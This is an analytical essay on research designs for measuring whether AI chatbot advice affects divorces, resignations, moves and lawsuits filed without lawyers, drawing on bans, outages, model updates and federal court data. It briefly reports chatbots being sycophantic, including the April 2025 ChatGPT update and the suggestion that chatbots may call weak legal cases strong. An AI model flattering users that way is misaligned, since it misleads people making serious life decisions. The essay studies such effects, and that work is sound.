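A bigger difficulty is that a chatbot gives each user a different answer, often adapted to what that user already wants, whereas everyone who watched a Brazilian soap opera saw the same story. Audits have found that chatbots lean consistently in one direction on some questions, but companies can change that direction with a new model. If one version encouraged break-ups and the next discouraged them, a study covering both might find no effect. Similarly, a study that combined the website and app periods of online dating could have missed the effects on divorce.

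How much follow-up a study needs depends on the decision. Eighteen months was enough to study the effect of *16 and Pregnant* because a birth follows conception by about nine months. Resignations and moves can also happen soon after a conversation with a chatbot. Divorce takes much longer, so a study of it would need several more years of data.

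## Using bans, outages and uneven access to AI as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes some people's access to AI, or the advice they get from it, for reasons unrelated to their own decisions. Several have already happened, from a four-week national ban to outages lasting minutes. Researchers have used them to study programmers, investors and internet users, but no study appears to have used one to measure a change in divorces, resignations or moves.

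### Italy's four-week ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians lost access until 28 April. People in neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers can compare the two groups using difference-in-differences.

Three analyses did this with software developers, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Their results conflict. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two business days of the ban, Italian developers' daily chance of releasing finished software fell by about half from its usual 2.4%, then recovered. The fall appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and broader measures of output showed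 no clear change.

Many Italians quickly found ways around the ban. Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that developers released less because they were busy evading the block. If so, the fall in releases reflects the disruption of suddenly losing a tool, which may differ from the effect of never having had it.

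Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. They found no significant overall effect, and their confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 4% in the share of developers producing something on a given day. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban, but the effect then shrank.

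In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks: eight before the ban, four during it and four after. During the ban, Italians' output of new projects, code updates and proposed changes fell by 6.4%. Among the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2%.

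Bonabi and colleagues argue that the earlier analysis covered too few days. The short period can't fully explain the conflicting results, because their own results were similar when they used only the first week of the ban. The two teams also defined inexperience differently, and one measured whether developers did anything on a given day while the other counted how much they did in a week.

The countries' trends may also not have been quite parallel. In the weekly estimates, Italian output seems to have been falling relative to output in France and Portugal before the ban, although no single week's difference is statistically significant. Measured against only the last four weeks before the ban, the fall during the ban would be about 4% instead of 6.4%. Knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, didn't clearly change during the ban but was 9.6% higher after it than before.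 Bonabi and colleagues suggest that developers used the time ChatGPT saved them to help others. But they had ChatGPT before the ban too, so something else may have changed in one of the countries.

A ban on one product also leaves others available. During Italy's ban, developers could still use GitHub Copilot, which completes code. The two teams disagree about whether Italians could have switched to Claude or Google's Bard.

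### Why a short ban reveals little about divorce

A programmer who loses access to ChatGPT may write less code the same day, and GitHub records developers' activity daily, but divorce is a much slower process. In the earlier American example, AI advice caused 18,000 additional divorces a year. A four-week ban would prevent about 1,400 of them, or 0.2% of the annual national total, even if nobody evaded it. That is far below the smallest change a researcher could reliably detect in a single year's total, which was about 7%.

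The 1,400 missing divorces would also be spread over several years, because couples take different lengths of time to go from separation to court. And many people who would have asked AI about their marriage during the ban would ask after the ban ended.

A short ban could reveal more about decisions with a deadline than about those people can postpone until the ban ends. If a country blocked chatbots during the two weeks when students choose their universities, researchers could measure how the students' choices differed from those of earlier years. They could then compare that difference with the change over the same period in a country without a ban.

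Longer restrictions would be better for studying slower decisions, but the existing ones are hard to use. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Iran and Russia among the countries where ChatGPT isn't accessible. These countries differ from their neighbours in many ways that affect marriage and work, and China has popular chatbots of its own.

### Outages and fast decisions

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that people traded fewer American shares while ChatGPT was down. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. The outages came on different days and at different times, so regular trading patterns are unlikely to explain the fall. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10% of average trading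 volume, but Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, another article from the same university, puts it at roughly 6%.

The details are consistent with investors asking ChatGPT for analysis. Trading didn't drop until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that few people were using ChatGPT to place trades. Trading also fell more for companies that had just released news, which gave investors something new to ask about.

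Researchers can also use outages to test whether AI affects which way people trade. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (WashU Olin, 2025) reports that small investors began to trade in line with an AI's reading of the news after ChatGPT's release, and did so less during outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by Xiaoxue He, uses 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 and reports evidence that AI leads small investors to trade alike. A researcher studying life decisions could look for the same patterns, for instance by checking whether job applicants choose a wider range of employers while chatbots are down.

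Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, has published a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services in 2025 and 2026, so researchers no longer have to collect the outages themselves. Wu used it to study people who write automatic trading programs for Ethereum, a public ledger of transactions. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of people releasing a new program fell by about a third. Programs already in operation kept trading as usual, and the number of people releasing other kinds of software didn't fall. These two results serve as negative controls, since a general internet failure would probably have disrupted both activities too.

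The days after an outage show whether people cancelled their plans or only postponed them. In Wu's estimates, releases were 33% below normal on the day of the disruption, 18% and 34% below on the next two days, and 23% above on the third day after it. The rebound made up about a quarter of the loss, but it could have been due to chance. For life decisions, a full rebound would mean that the outage had delayed people by a day or two without changing what they decided.

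Outages don't always happen at random. Overload caused 19% of the registry's AI disruptions with a known cause, and most of the companies' reports give no cause. Suppose a chatbot fails on the evening exam results come out because so many students are asking it about universities. Applications would have been unusual that evening even if the chatbot had worked. People can also switch to a rival chatbot during an outage, and Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions usually have several AI tools.

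This design works only for decisions that people make quickly, as resignations illustrate. In the earlier example, AI advice caused 320,000 additional quits a year, or about 880 of the 104,000 quits on an average day. If everybody acted on advice immediately, a full day without any AI would lower that day's quits by 880, about 2.7 times the chance variation. A two-hour outage would lower them by about 70, which is less than the chance variation for two hours. Real quits also vary with the day of the week and the time of the month, and most people thinking of resigning would ask the AI again the next morning.

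Outages are suited to studying decisions that people make within hours and computers record to the minute, such as booking a doctor's appointment or accepting a job offer. The best case may be an outage on the last evening when applicants can change their list of universities, because any advice they miss that evening would come too late to use.

### Predicting who would adopt ChatGPT from earlier habits

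Somebody who has lost a job might start using ChatGPT to write applications, and might also move house. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tried to avoid this problem by predicting ChatGPT use from what households did online in 2021. They had browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households, 42,886 of which were in the main analysis:

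1. An AI model listed five main activities for each website and judged which of them ChatGPT could do or help with.
2. The researchers scored each household by the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five activities. These sites include Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet and the job site Indeed.
3. They checked whether the score predicted ChatGPT use by the end of 2024 among households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area.
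4. They compared changes in browsing between 2022 and 2024 for households with higher and lower scores, and divided the difference by the difference in ChatGPT use.

The score is an instrumental variable, like MTV's earlier audience in the study of teenage births. A household whose score was one standard deviation higher was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, in a sample where about 16% had. Its browsing of leisure sites also grew by about 4% more. Dividing the second effect by the first, Blank and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 among households that adopted it because of these habits. They suggest that ChatGPT saved people time on other tasks, but such a large increase is hard to believe. The share of browsing time spent on job-search sites didn't change significantly.

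To use this method for life decisions, a researcher must assume that browsing habits in 2021 are connected with later divorces or job changes only through ChatGPT use. That is doubtful for job changes, because somebody who spent much of 2021 on Indeed has a higher score and may also be more likely to change jobs in 2023, with or without ChatGPT. Students who used study sites in 2021 were also likely to graduate, move and start work within a few years. The problem is less obvious for divorce, but it still exists, because Reddit counts towards the score and some people go there with marital problems.

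Blank and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting for the broad kinds of website each household visited. A researcher could also leave job and advice sites out of the score and then test the assumption, which fails if the score predicts divorces or job changes from before ChatGPT existed.

Even a small failure would matter, because dividing by 0.025 multiplies any error by 40. Suppose couples with a score one standard deviation higher divorce 0.05 percentage points more often each year for reasons unrelated to AI. The estimated effect of using ChatGPT would then be a rise of 2 percentage points in the yearly risk of divorce, which is more than the average risk of 1.2%.

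The same division makes real effects hard to detect. With 42,886 married couples and a yearly divorce rate of 1.17%, the difference in divorce rate per standard deviation of the score has a standard error of √(0.0117 × 0.9883/42,886), or about 0.05 percentage points. The smallest detectable difference is 2.8 times as large, about 0.15 points. Dividing by 0.025 gives about 6 points, so the method could reliably detect an effect only if using ChatGPT raised the yearly risk of divorce from about 1% to about 7%.

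Researchers would also have to link the browsing records to court or payroll records. The browsing data leave out phones, on which many people probably discuss their relationships, and couples who separate may drop out of the panel when one of them takes the computer.

*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used the date of adoption instead. The study covered 2,041 households that began using chatbots regularly between December 2022 and December 2023, and compared early adopters with households that hadn't started yet. From about 20 weeks after adoption, early adopters' use of traditional search engines was more than 20% lower.

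This comparison avoids bias from differences between people who adopt AI and people who never do, but it assumes that the date of adoption is unrelated to other changes in their lives. A spouse may start using a chatbot because the marriage is failing. The sample would also be far too small to detect a change in divorce, since 2,041 couples at average risk would have only about 24 divorces a year.

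### Comparing what AI favours with what it doesn't

Once most people have access to AI, researchers may struggle to find a population without it, but they can still compare things that AI favours with things it doesn't. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) does this with words. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", much more often than people do. The team tracked these words in 737,083 hours of podcasts, keeping only unscripted conversations so that speakers weren't reading out text written by ChatGPT.

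The team used synthetic control. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. The mix's later path is an estimate of how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than its mix predicted (confidence interval 22% to 63%). In a sample of podcasts on all topics, the increase was 9%.

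To check the method, the researchers applied it to the comparison words, and very few of these departed as far from their own mixes. They also tried 28 false start dates from before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and found no unusual rise in the words it favours most. Across 3,535 words, those that ChatGPT favours more strongly tended to rise more, which is harder to explain by a general change in how people speak.

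Synthetic control could also show whether chatbots are sending people to particular towns. An audit would first identify the towns that chatbots recommend much more often than people do. A researcher would then compare arrivals in each one with arrivals in a weighted mix of other towns, chosen so that the mix matches the town's past arrivals. If chatbots are responsible, arrivals should rise most in the towns where the gap between chatbots' and people's recommendations is largest.

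However, newspapers might have begun recommending the same towns. People who choose a favoured town also don't move elsewhere, which lowers arrivals in the comparison towns and exaggerates the effect. Yakura and colleagues left words with similar meanings out of their mixes because ChatGPT may affect those words too. The national divorce rate is harder to study this way because it's difficult to find a similar series that AI advice doesn't affect.

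### What 66 false start dates showed

If chatbots have replaced other people as a source of advice, fewer people should be asking strangers for help online. Earlier studies reported falls of 8% to 25% on Reddit and a site for programming questions after ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical information, on topics such as law, money or health, with 90 hobby communities. It compared the six months after the release with the same months a year earlier.

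Posts to the information communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The rise could be due to chance, but the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. The researchers calculated that the design could reliably detect only a fall of about 14% or more. The interval excludes much smaller falls than that partly because the estimate happened to be positive.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the comparison at 66 placebo dates before ChatGPT existed. For the information communities, the estimated effects at these dates averaged close to zero, which supports the main result. Six communities where people ask questions out of curiosity had already been shrinking for years. Their posts fell by a statistically significant 18% after ChatGPT's release, but the same method also found an average fall of about 18% at the placebo dates.

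Relationship advice belongs to a separate group of 29 communities where people look for human support. Posts to these communities barely changed after ChatGPT's release. At the placebo dates, they had risen by an average of 11% a year relative to the hobby communities, but the results ranged from a fall of 17% to a rise of 27%, so a year with no growth wasn't unusual. Although ChatGPT might have stopped their growth, the study can't show whether people have begun taking their relationship problems to AI instead of Reddit.

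A study of divorce or quitting should include the same check but would have fewer dates to work with. Ibrahim and Zaki had nearly six years of monthly counts, and even their 66 tests overlapped too heavily to be independent. A researcher with yearly divorce figures might have only a dozen or so dates.

### When the advice itself changes

AI companies often change how their models respond, and a change can reach millions of people who didn't ask for it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began withdrawing it. A person who asked about their marriage that weekend got more flattering answers than someone who had asked two weeks earlier, and they probably didn't choose when to ask based on OpenAI's plans.

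An effect on divorce would be too small to see in the national figures. In the earlier example, 3 million couples a year ask an AI whether to separate, so about 33,000 would have asked during the four days the sycophantic version was available. About 2,000 of them would divorce within a year anyway. If the sycophantic version raised that number by a tenth, it would add 200 divorces to a national total of 700,000.

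But a researcher who could identify those 33,000 couples could compare them with 33,000 who had asked earlier. The earlier calculation required about 25,000 couples per group to detect an effect of this size, so the comparison could work even though the update lasted only four days. The real number of couples would be smaller, because not everybody who consults an AI uses ChatGPT. The researcher would need:

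- the date of each conversation about ending a marriage, and the version of the model that answered
- the person's first message, which may show which way they were leaning before the model replied
- court records or a later survey showing who separated or divorced
- an audit of both versions using the same questions

The first message matters because sycophancy may push people in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged. Researchers have to do the audit while the model is available. Outside researchers could no longer ask the updated model new questions after OpenAI withdrew it.

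The same days two weeks earlier would be a better comparison than the same days one week earlier, which were the Easter weekend. People may have been arguing with their families then, or too busy to use a chatbot. The update also attracted a lot of publicity, which may have made some users more sceptical of what the chatbot had told them.

The effects of other changes are harder to isolate. A study of break-ups could use OpenAI's decision in August 2025 that ChatGPT should stop giving direct answers about them, but it would be hard to separate the effect of that decision from the effect of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o the same month. OpenAI soon let paying users return to GPT-4o, so the people who kept the old model were those who wanted it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this mostly affected people who were unusually attached to it, and losing it may have upset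 some of them regardless of the advice they got afterwards.

Claude Opus 4.7 is a more promising case because Anthropic measured how much less sycophantic it was than Opus 4.6. Researchers can use that difference to make a prediction and test it, though the newer model probably differed in other ways too. Releasing a model to randomly chosen users first would give a cleaner comparison than any of these dates.

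Researchers could also use age limits to compare people just below the limit with people just above it, who are otherwise very similar. In November 2025, for example, Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. But turning 18 also lets people sign contracts and, in many places, marry without their parents' consent, so researchers would have to check whether the difference between the two groups grew after the limit began. The method could be used to study leaving home or choosing a degree, but it would be less useful for decisions about marriage because few people that age are married. It would also miss teenagers who lie about their age or switch to another chatbot.

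No published study appears to have used any of these changes to measure an effect on life decisions. The closest evidence comes from the study of podcasts. Use of "delve" peaked in mid-2024 and then fell, ending 15% below its comparison series in science and technology podcasts. The fall began around the time OpenAI made GPT-4o available for free. But many people were also learning then that "delve" was typical of AI writing, so speakers may have begun avoiding it.

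### Which design suits which decision

| Decision | Most suitable natural experiment | Records needed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading shares or booking a doctor's appointment | Outages | Exact times of outages and decisions | People wait, or use another chatbot |
| Choosing a university | A ban or outage just before the deadline | Dated changes to application lists | Heavy demand near the deadline causes the outage |
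| Choosing where to move | Synthetic control, using towns that chatbots favour | An audit of recommendations, and monthly arrivals | Newspapers recommend the same towns |
| Quitting a job | A change of model | Dated conversations linked to payroll records | Layoffs or a change in hiring at the same time |
| Leaving an unmarried partner | A change of model | Dated conversations and a later survey | People who separate are harder to reach |
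| Divorcing | A change of model, with several years of follow-up | Dated conversations linked to court records | Both groups go on to get advice from later models |

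## A worked case: the rise in lawsuits filed without a lawyer

The rise in Americans suing without a lawyer is the closest researchers have come so far to finding a population-level shift in official records that they attribute to AI. Suing is a serious decision, though easier to reverse than a divorce because the person can drop the case. The records are unusually good because federal courts log every case and note whether each side had a lawyer, and researchers can often read the complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit. Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise AI caused, and nobody has shown that AI advice caused any of it.

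### The size and timing of the rise

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal 2005 onwards, excluding those brought by prisoners. Until 2022, people represented themselves in an average of 23,210 cases a year. In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, they did so in 41,490, or 79% more. Such cases rose from a long-run level of about 11% of all cases to 16.8%.

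| Fiscal year | Share in the courts' annual tables | Share in the case-level database |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 11% | 14.1% |
| 2020 | about 11% | 12.6% |
| 2021 | about 11% | 12.5% |
| 2022 | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| 2023 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

The two official sources give different figures for the share of lawsuits filed without a lawyer, probably because Shah and Levy could remove large coordinated lawsuits more thoroughly from the second. Both show that share rising by more than five percentage points after 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months into fiscal 2023.

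Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted only plaintiffs, the people who sue. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. This isn't independent confirmation, because both studies use the same federal records, but Cohen-Sasson also tested the shape of the change with a model of this form:

share = a + b × t + c × A + d × s

- t is the number of quarters since the data begin, so b is the old trend.
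- A is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, so c is any immediate jump.
- s is the number of quarters since the release, so d is the change in the trend.

The jump was 1.1 points, small enough to be due to chance. The trend steepened by 0.73 points a quarter, far too much to be due to chance, and by late 2025 the share was about 8 points higher than if the old trend had continued. One would expect a gradual rise as people take up chatbots. But the model has no comparison group, so any other cause that grew steadily after 2022 would produce the same result.

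### Narrowing the possible causes

In all but six states, people without lawyers were involved in more cases in fiscal 2025 than in the state's highest year between 2005 and 2022. A local campaign or a new rule in one court therefore can't explain the rise, but a national cause could.

The rise also came from plaintiffs. Shah and Levy found that cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. If the main cause were more people being sued, the number of defendants without lawyers should have risen.

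Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into two groups by how often people represented themselves before 2022. The "simple" group includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and the "complex" group includes patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. The courts publish standard complaint forms for about 63% of the simple cases and none of the complex ones. This fits the idea that AI helps most where writing the complaint is most of the work.

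The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the groups started with different shares of self-represented cases. If self-represented cases rise by 60% everywhere and other cases don't change, a 20% share rises to 29% while a 5% share rises only to 8%. Shah and Levy's figures on court activity imply that self-represented cases in spring 2025 were about 88% above their earlier average in the simple group and 80% above it in the complex group. A burst of immigration cases in Vermont may account for up to half of the complex group's growth, so self-represented cases probably did grow faster in the simple group, but by less than the shares suggest.

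Cohen-Sasson's finer breakdown is more convincing. The self-represented share rose from 28.2% to 35.6% in civil rights cases and from 11.2% to 19.5% in a mixed category of cases under other federal statutes. It hardly changed in intellectual property cases and fell by 2.3 points in Social Security cases. A cause that made everybody more likely to go without a lawyer would have raised the share in all four categories.

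### New lawsuits or fewer lawyers?

People who used to hire lawyers may now do the work themselves with AI. Shah and Levy call them "switchers", and call people who would not otherwise have sued "entrants". Only entrants have changed their decision about whether to sue. Suppose a lawyer's price is p and a lawyer is worth V to someone who is suing, counting both the better expected result and the effort saved. The person hires a lawyer if V is at least p. If AI makes it easier to sue without one, V falls by some amount a, and people whose V was between p and p + a become switchers. Entrants are people for whom suing wasn't worthwhile, with or without a lawyer, until AI made it easier.

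If the whole increase came from people who switched from hiring a lawyer to representing themselves, cases with lawyers should have fallen by as much as self-represented cases rose. They didn't fall in Shah and Levy's data, and in Cohen-Sasson's they fell by about 1,020 a quarter while self-represented cases rose by 2,270. Even if that entire drop came from people switching, more than half of the increase would still be additional lawsuits. But more people could have switched if lawyers replaced the clients they lost with new ones.

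### AI-written text as a marker of exposure

Court records don't show who used a chatbot, so both studies looked for signs of AI in the complaints. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and two of the 200 from 2023, but the flagged share reached 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and probably underrepresents those written by people without lawyers, because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the documents in the public archive.

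Cohen-Sasson studied 12,842 complaints, all from people without lawyers, and built a separate measure:

1. Score each complaint on three features: how much its sentences vary in length (AI text varies less), how often it uses words that AI favours, and how varied its vocabulary is.
2. Rank the complaints on each feature, and flag those whose average rank is above roughly the 75th percentile.
3. Subtract the share of complaints from before ChatGPT that pass the same threshold.

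The remainder was 13.9% of freely written complaints, 4.3% of those on court forms, and 9.8% overall. The close correlation between the flagged share and ChatGPT's user numbers is weak evidence, because any two series that keep rising will correlate. Better evidence is that all three features appeared together in 8.3% of complaints after the release, up from 2.1% before. The later figure is 2.6 times the rate expected if the features were unrelated, compared with 1.3 times for the earlier one.

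Self-represented plaintiffs brought an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it, so the increase makes up about 35% of the later cases. If only about 10% of complaints show signs of AI drafting, they can account for at most about 28% of the increase. Either the measure of AI drafting misses most of the complaints that AI helped with, or something else caused much of the rise.

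It may well miss many, since people can edit AI text or use a chatbot for research and write the complaint themselves. The 10% also covers only two categories of case. Pangram's results allow for a larger AI effect. In fiscal 2025, the additional self-represented cases were about 7% of all cases, and Pangram flagged 10.5% of complaints. The flagged complaints could account for the whole increase if most came from people without lawyers, but Shah and Levy don't report how many did.

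### What the critics say

Jason Tashea, who works on technology at the National Center for State Courts, sets out the fullest criticism in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. Tashea also makes the main objections in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, carried by MLex. The central objection is that AI text in a complaint shows only that somebody used AI to write it, and people now use AI to write everything. Tashea told Law360 that nobody has been able to answer the question that matters, "Is AI driving litigation that otherwise would not have come to court?"

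Tashea offers other explanations too. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people were falling behind on credit cards and car loans, which left them unable to afford a lawyer. Simple cases also tend to involve people with less money than patent or securities cases do, so hardship would concentrate the increase in simple cases, just as AI would. And self-represented cases rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, from 10% of the federal total to 14%, before chatbots could have been the cause.

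The other objections concern timing and measurement. Filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. The largest yearly increase came in 2025, when federal agencies were dropping enforcement actions, which may have left people to sue for themselves. Tashea also distrusts Pangram because the benchmark Shah and Levy cite didn't test it on legal text. Other detectors have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers and missed paraphrased AI text.

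Neither team appears to have published a reply. Shah told Law360 that the results are "overwhelmingly only really consistent with" the spread of a general-purpose technology, and Cohen-Sasson told it the cause "has to be something to do with the emergence of AI". Shah and Levy are more careful in their paper, where they write that they don't claim to identify a causal effect, because everybody got access to the same models at once and the only available comparison is with earlier years.

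### Which objections hold up

Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false positives on legal text appear to be rare. Some of those complaints were presumably written by non-native speakers. If Pangram misses paraphrased text, the true rate of AI use is higher than 18%.

In the case-level database, the self-represented share rose from 12.5% in 2021 to 14.1% in 2022, which only returned it to its 2019 level. It then rose almost six percentage points further.

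Federal agencies retreated too late to explain the start of the rise. By the end of fiscal 2024, months before the change of administration, the share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5%. But more than half of the increase in the number of cases came in fiscal 2025, and federal policy may have contributed to that. The simple group includes petitions from immigration detainees, who probably have little access to chatbots. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Colorado expects such petitions, together with AI-assisted lawsuits, to double the court's civil caseload in 2026.

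Financial hardship is harder to rule out as a cause. The fall in self-represented defendants counts against the idea that people were in court because creditors had sued them, although most debt collection cases are in state courts. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Applying those shares to the quarterly averages gives a rise of about 31% in cases with a waiver and about 72% in cases without one, so roughly three-quarters of the increase came from people without a waiver. But many people who can pay the $405 filing fee can't afford a lawyer, and money trouble can lead somebody to sue a lender or a former employer.

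The case-type evidence doesn't settle whether AI caused the rise, for the reason Tashea gives. Using complex cases as a comparison group assumes that, without AI, filings without a lawyer would have followed parallel trends in complex and simpler cases, but tighter household budgets would affect the two groups differently.

Sources disagree about the size of the earlier rise. Law360 reports nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, Tashea reports 42% between 2008 and 2012, and Shah and Levy cite earlier research that found the self-represented share stable through the recession. Even 42% is much less than the recent 79%. Hardship alone could explain the recent rise only if the debt problems of 2023 to 2025 sent more people to court than the worst recession in decades did. AI therefore probably caused part of the increase, but nobody can yet say how much.

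To narrow down the cause further, researchers could fit Cohen-Sasson's model with 2008 as a placebo date and see how large an "effect" a recession produces by itself. They could also check whether self-represented cases rose most in the states where missed debt payments rose most, or in those where people use chatbots most.

### Advice or cheaper paperwork?

In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy suggests that the number of potential complaints stays about the same, while AI makes it easier to bring them to court. That explanation has little to do with advice.

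Several individual cases fit that account. Law360 reports that Nan Zhong, a Google manager who sued four universities that had rejected his son, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before turning to AI. He had evidently already decided to sue, and AI made it possible. TechSpot describes a Minnesota man who first sued without AI, in a handwritten complaint that the court dismissed within a month. He returned three months later with help from ChatGPT and Claude, and made 50 more filings.

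In Vermont, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, nearly all filed by immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide their delayed applications. They got the suggestion to sue from other people and used AI to write the petitions. Online groups shared instructions, and one post recommended having Microsoft's Copilot draft the petition and paying a lawyer $150 to check it.

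Advice may also play some part. Courts already offered forms for most simple cases, so the difficulty of writing a complaint can't have been the only obstacle. Shah and Levy note that a chatbot may tell people about a legal claim they didn't know they had. Cohen-Sasson suggests that sycophancy may also contribute, because a chatbot may agree that a weak case is strong when a lawyer would often warn the client that it is weak.

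The outcomes don't show which explanation is right. Among freely written complaints in finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of those flagged as AI-written and 53.6% of the rest. Flagged cases also more often ended before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Plaintiffs won about three of 47 judgments in flagged cases and 28 of 333 in the others, but these numbers are too small to compare. Bad advice could explain the extra dismissals, but so could easier drafting, which lets people file weak cases that weren't worth the effort before.

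Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes across all self-represented cases, with the dismissal rate going from about 60% to 63%. This is compatible with 14% of complaints having a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, which would raise the overall rate by only about one point.

Linking dated chatbot conversations to court records would help researchers distinguish people who sued because of a chatbot's advice from people who only used it to prepare the paperwork. A person who first asks "Do I have a case?" and sues a month later may have acted on advice, whereas one who begins by asking for a draft complaint against a named employer had probably already decided to sue. Researchers should also survey people who had a legal dispute and didn't sue, because a chatbot's advice may have dissuaded some of them.

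A trial could give a firmer answer. A legal aid centre could randomly assign people with a dispute to one of four services:

- the centre's usual help
- a chatbot that assesses whether they should sue but drafts nothing
- a chatbot that drafts documents but gives no opinion on the case
- a chatbot that does both

Court records would show who sued. If 20% would sue with the usual help, detecting a rise to 25% requires about 1,000 people per group, provided everyone uses the service they are assigned.

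### What this means for divorce

Some people also use AI to file for divorce without a lawyer. The Law Gazette reports that members of British divorce groups on Facebook often advise each other to represent themselves with AI. American divorces go through state courts, so the federal figures don't include them. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts, where the rules are simpler.

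The number of people divorcing without lawyers can rise while the total number of divorces stays the same. Suppose 1,000 couples divorce in a state each year, 600 of them without lawyers, and AI raises that to 750. The self-represented share goes from 60% to 75%, but there are still 1,000 divorces. Researchers therefore need the total number of divorces as well as the share without lawyers.

AI-written text would also be a poorer marker of exposure to AI advice in divorce cases, because many couples use standard forms. Cohen-Sasson's measure picked up less than a third as much AI drafting in form complaints as in freely written ones. Longer documents, such as statements in custody disputes, might show more. Detectors can work in state courts if researchers adapt them to legal language. Stanford researchers who did so found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding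 debt collection, in two Californian counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). But a detector would miss someone who asked an AI whether to leave their spouse and then filled in the form by hand.

The difference in scale from the divorce example is just as important. Self-represented lawsuits rose by 79% after a long period of relative stability, and researchers still disagree about the cause. In the divorce example, the rise was 2.6%, and that series often moves by that much.

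Researchers can separate the effect of AI advice from the effect of AI help with paperwork in the family courts by comparing divorces with other filings, which serve as a negative control. AI can help people apply to change their name or settle a dead relative's estate, but advice about leaving a partner should have little effect on how many people apply. If these applications and divorce filings by people without lawyers rise by about the same proportion, easier paperwork is the more likely cause. If divorce filings rise much faster, and the total number filed with or without a lawyer also rises, advice becomes a more plausible explanation.

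## A monitoring programme that AI companies and researchers could run

Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in lawsuits AI caused, partly because nobody recorded who had asked a chatbot whether to sue. Companies and researchers could start recording now who asks a chatbot whether to divorce, resign or move, before any shift appears in official statistics. Nobody appears to run such a programme, but most of its parts already exist.

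The costs below are rough estimates of computing and payments to participants. They leave out staff, who might well cost more.

| Part | Who could run it | Data | Rough cost | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of each new version | Companies | Test questions, with human answers for comparison | $15,000 for the human answers, which are reusable | Days | Doesn't show what people do |
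| Log of model changes and regional counts | Companies | Conversations | $5,000 a month | A month | Counts who asks, not who acts |
| Follow-up surveys | Companies | Survey answers linked to conversations | $300,000 for 10,000 people | A year | No comparison group |
| Holdback | Companies with outside researchers | As above, plus official records | $840,000 for 28,000 people | Six months to several years | Compares one AI answer with another |
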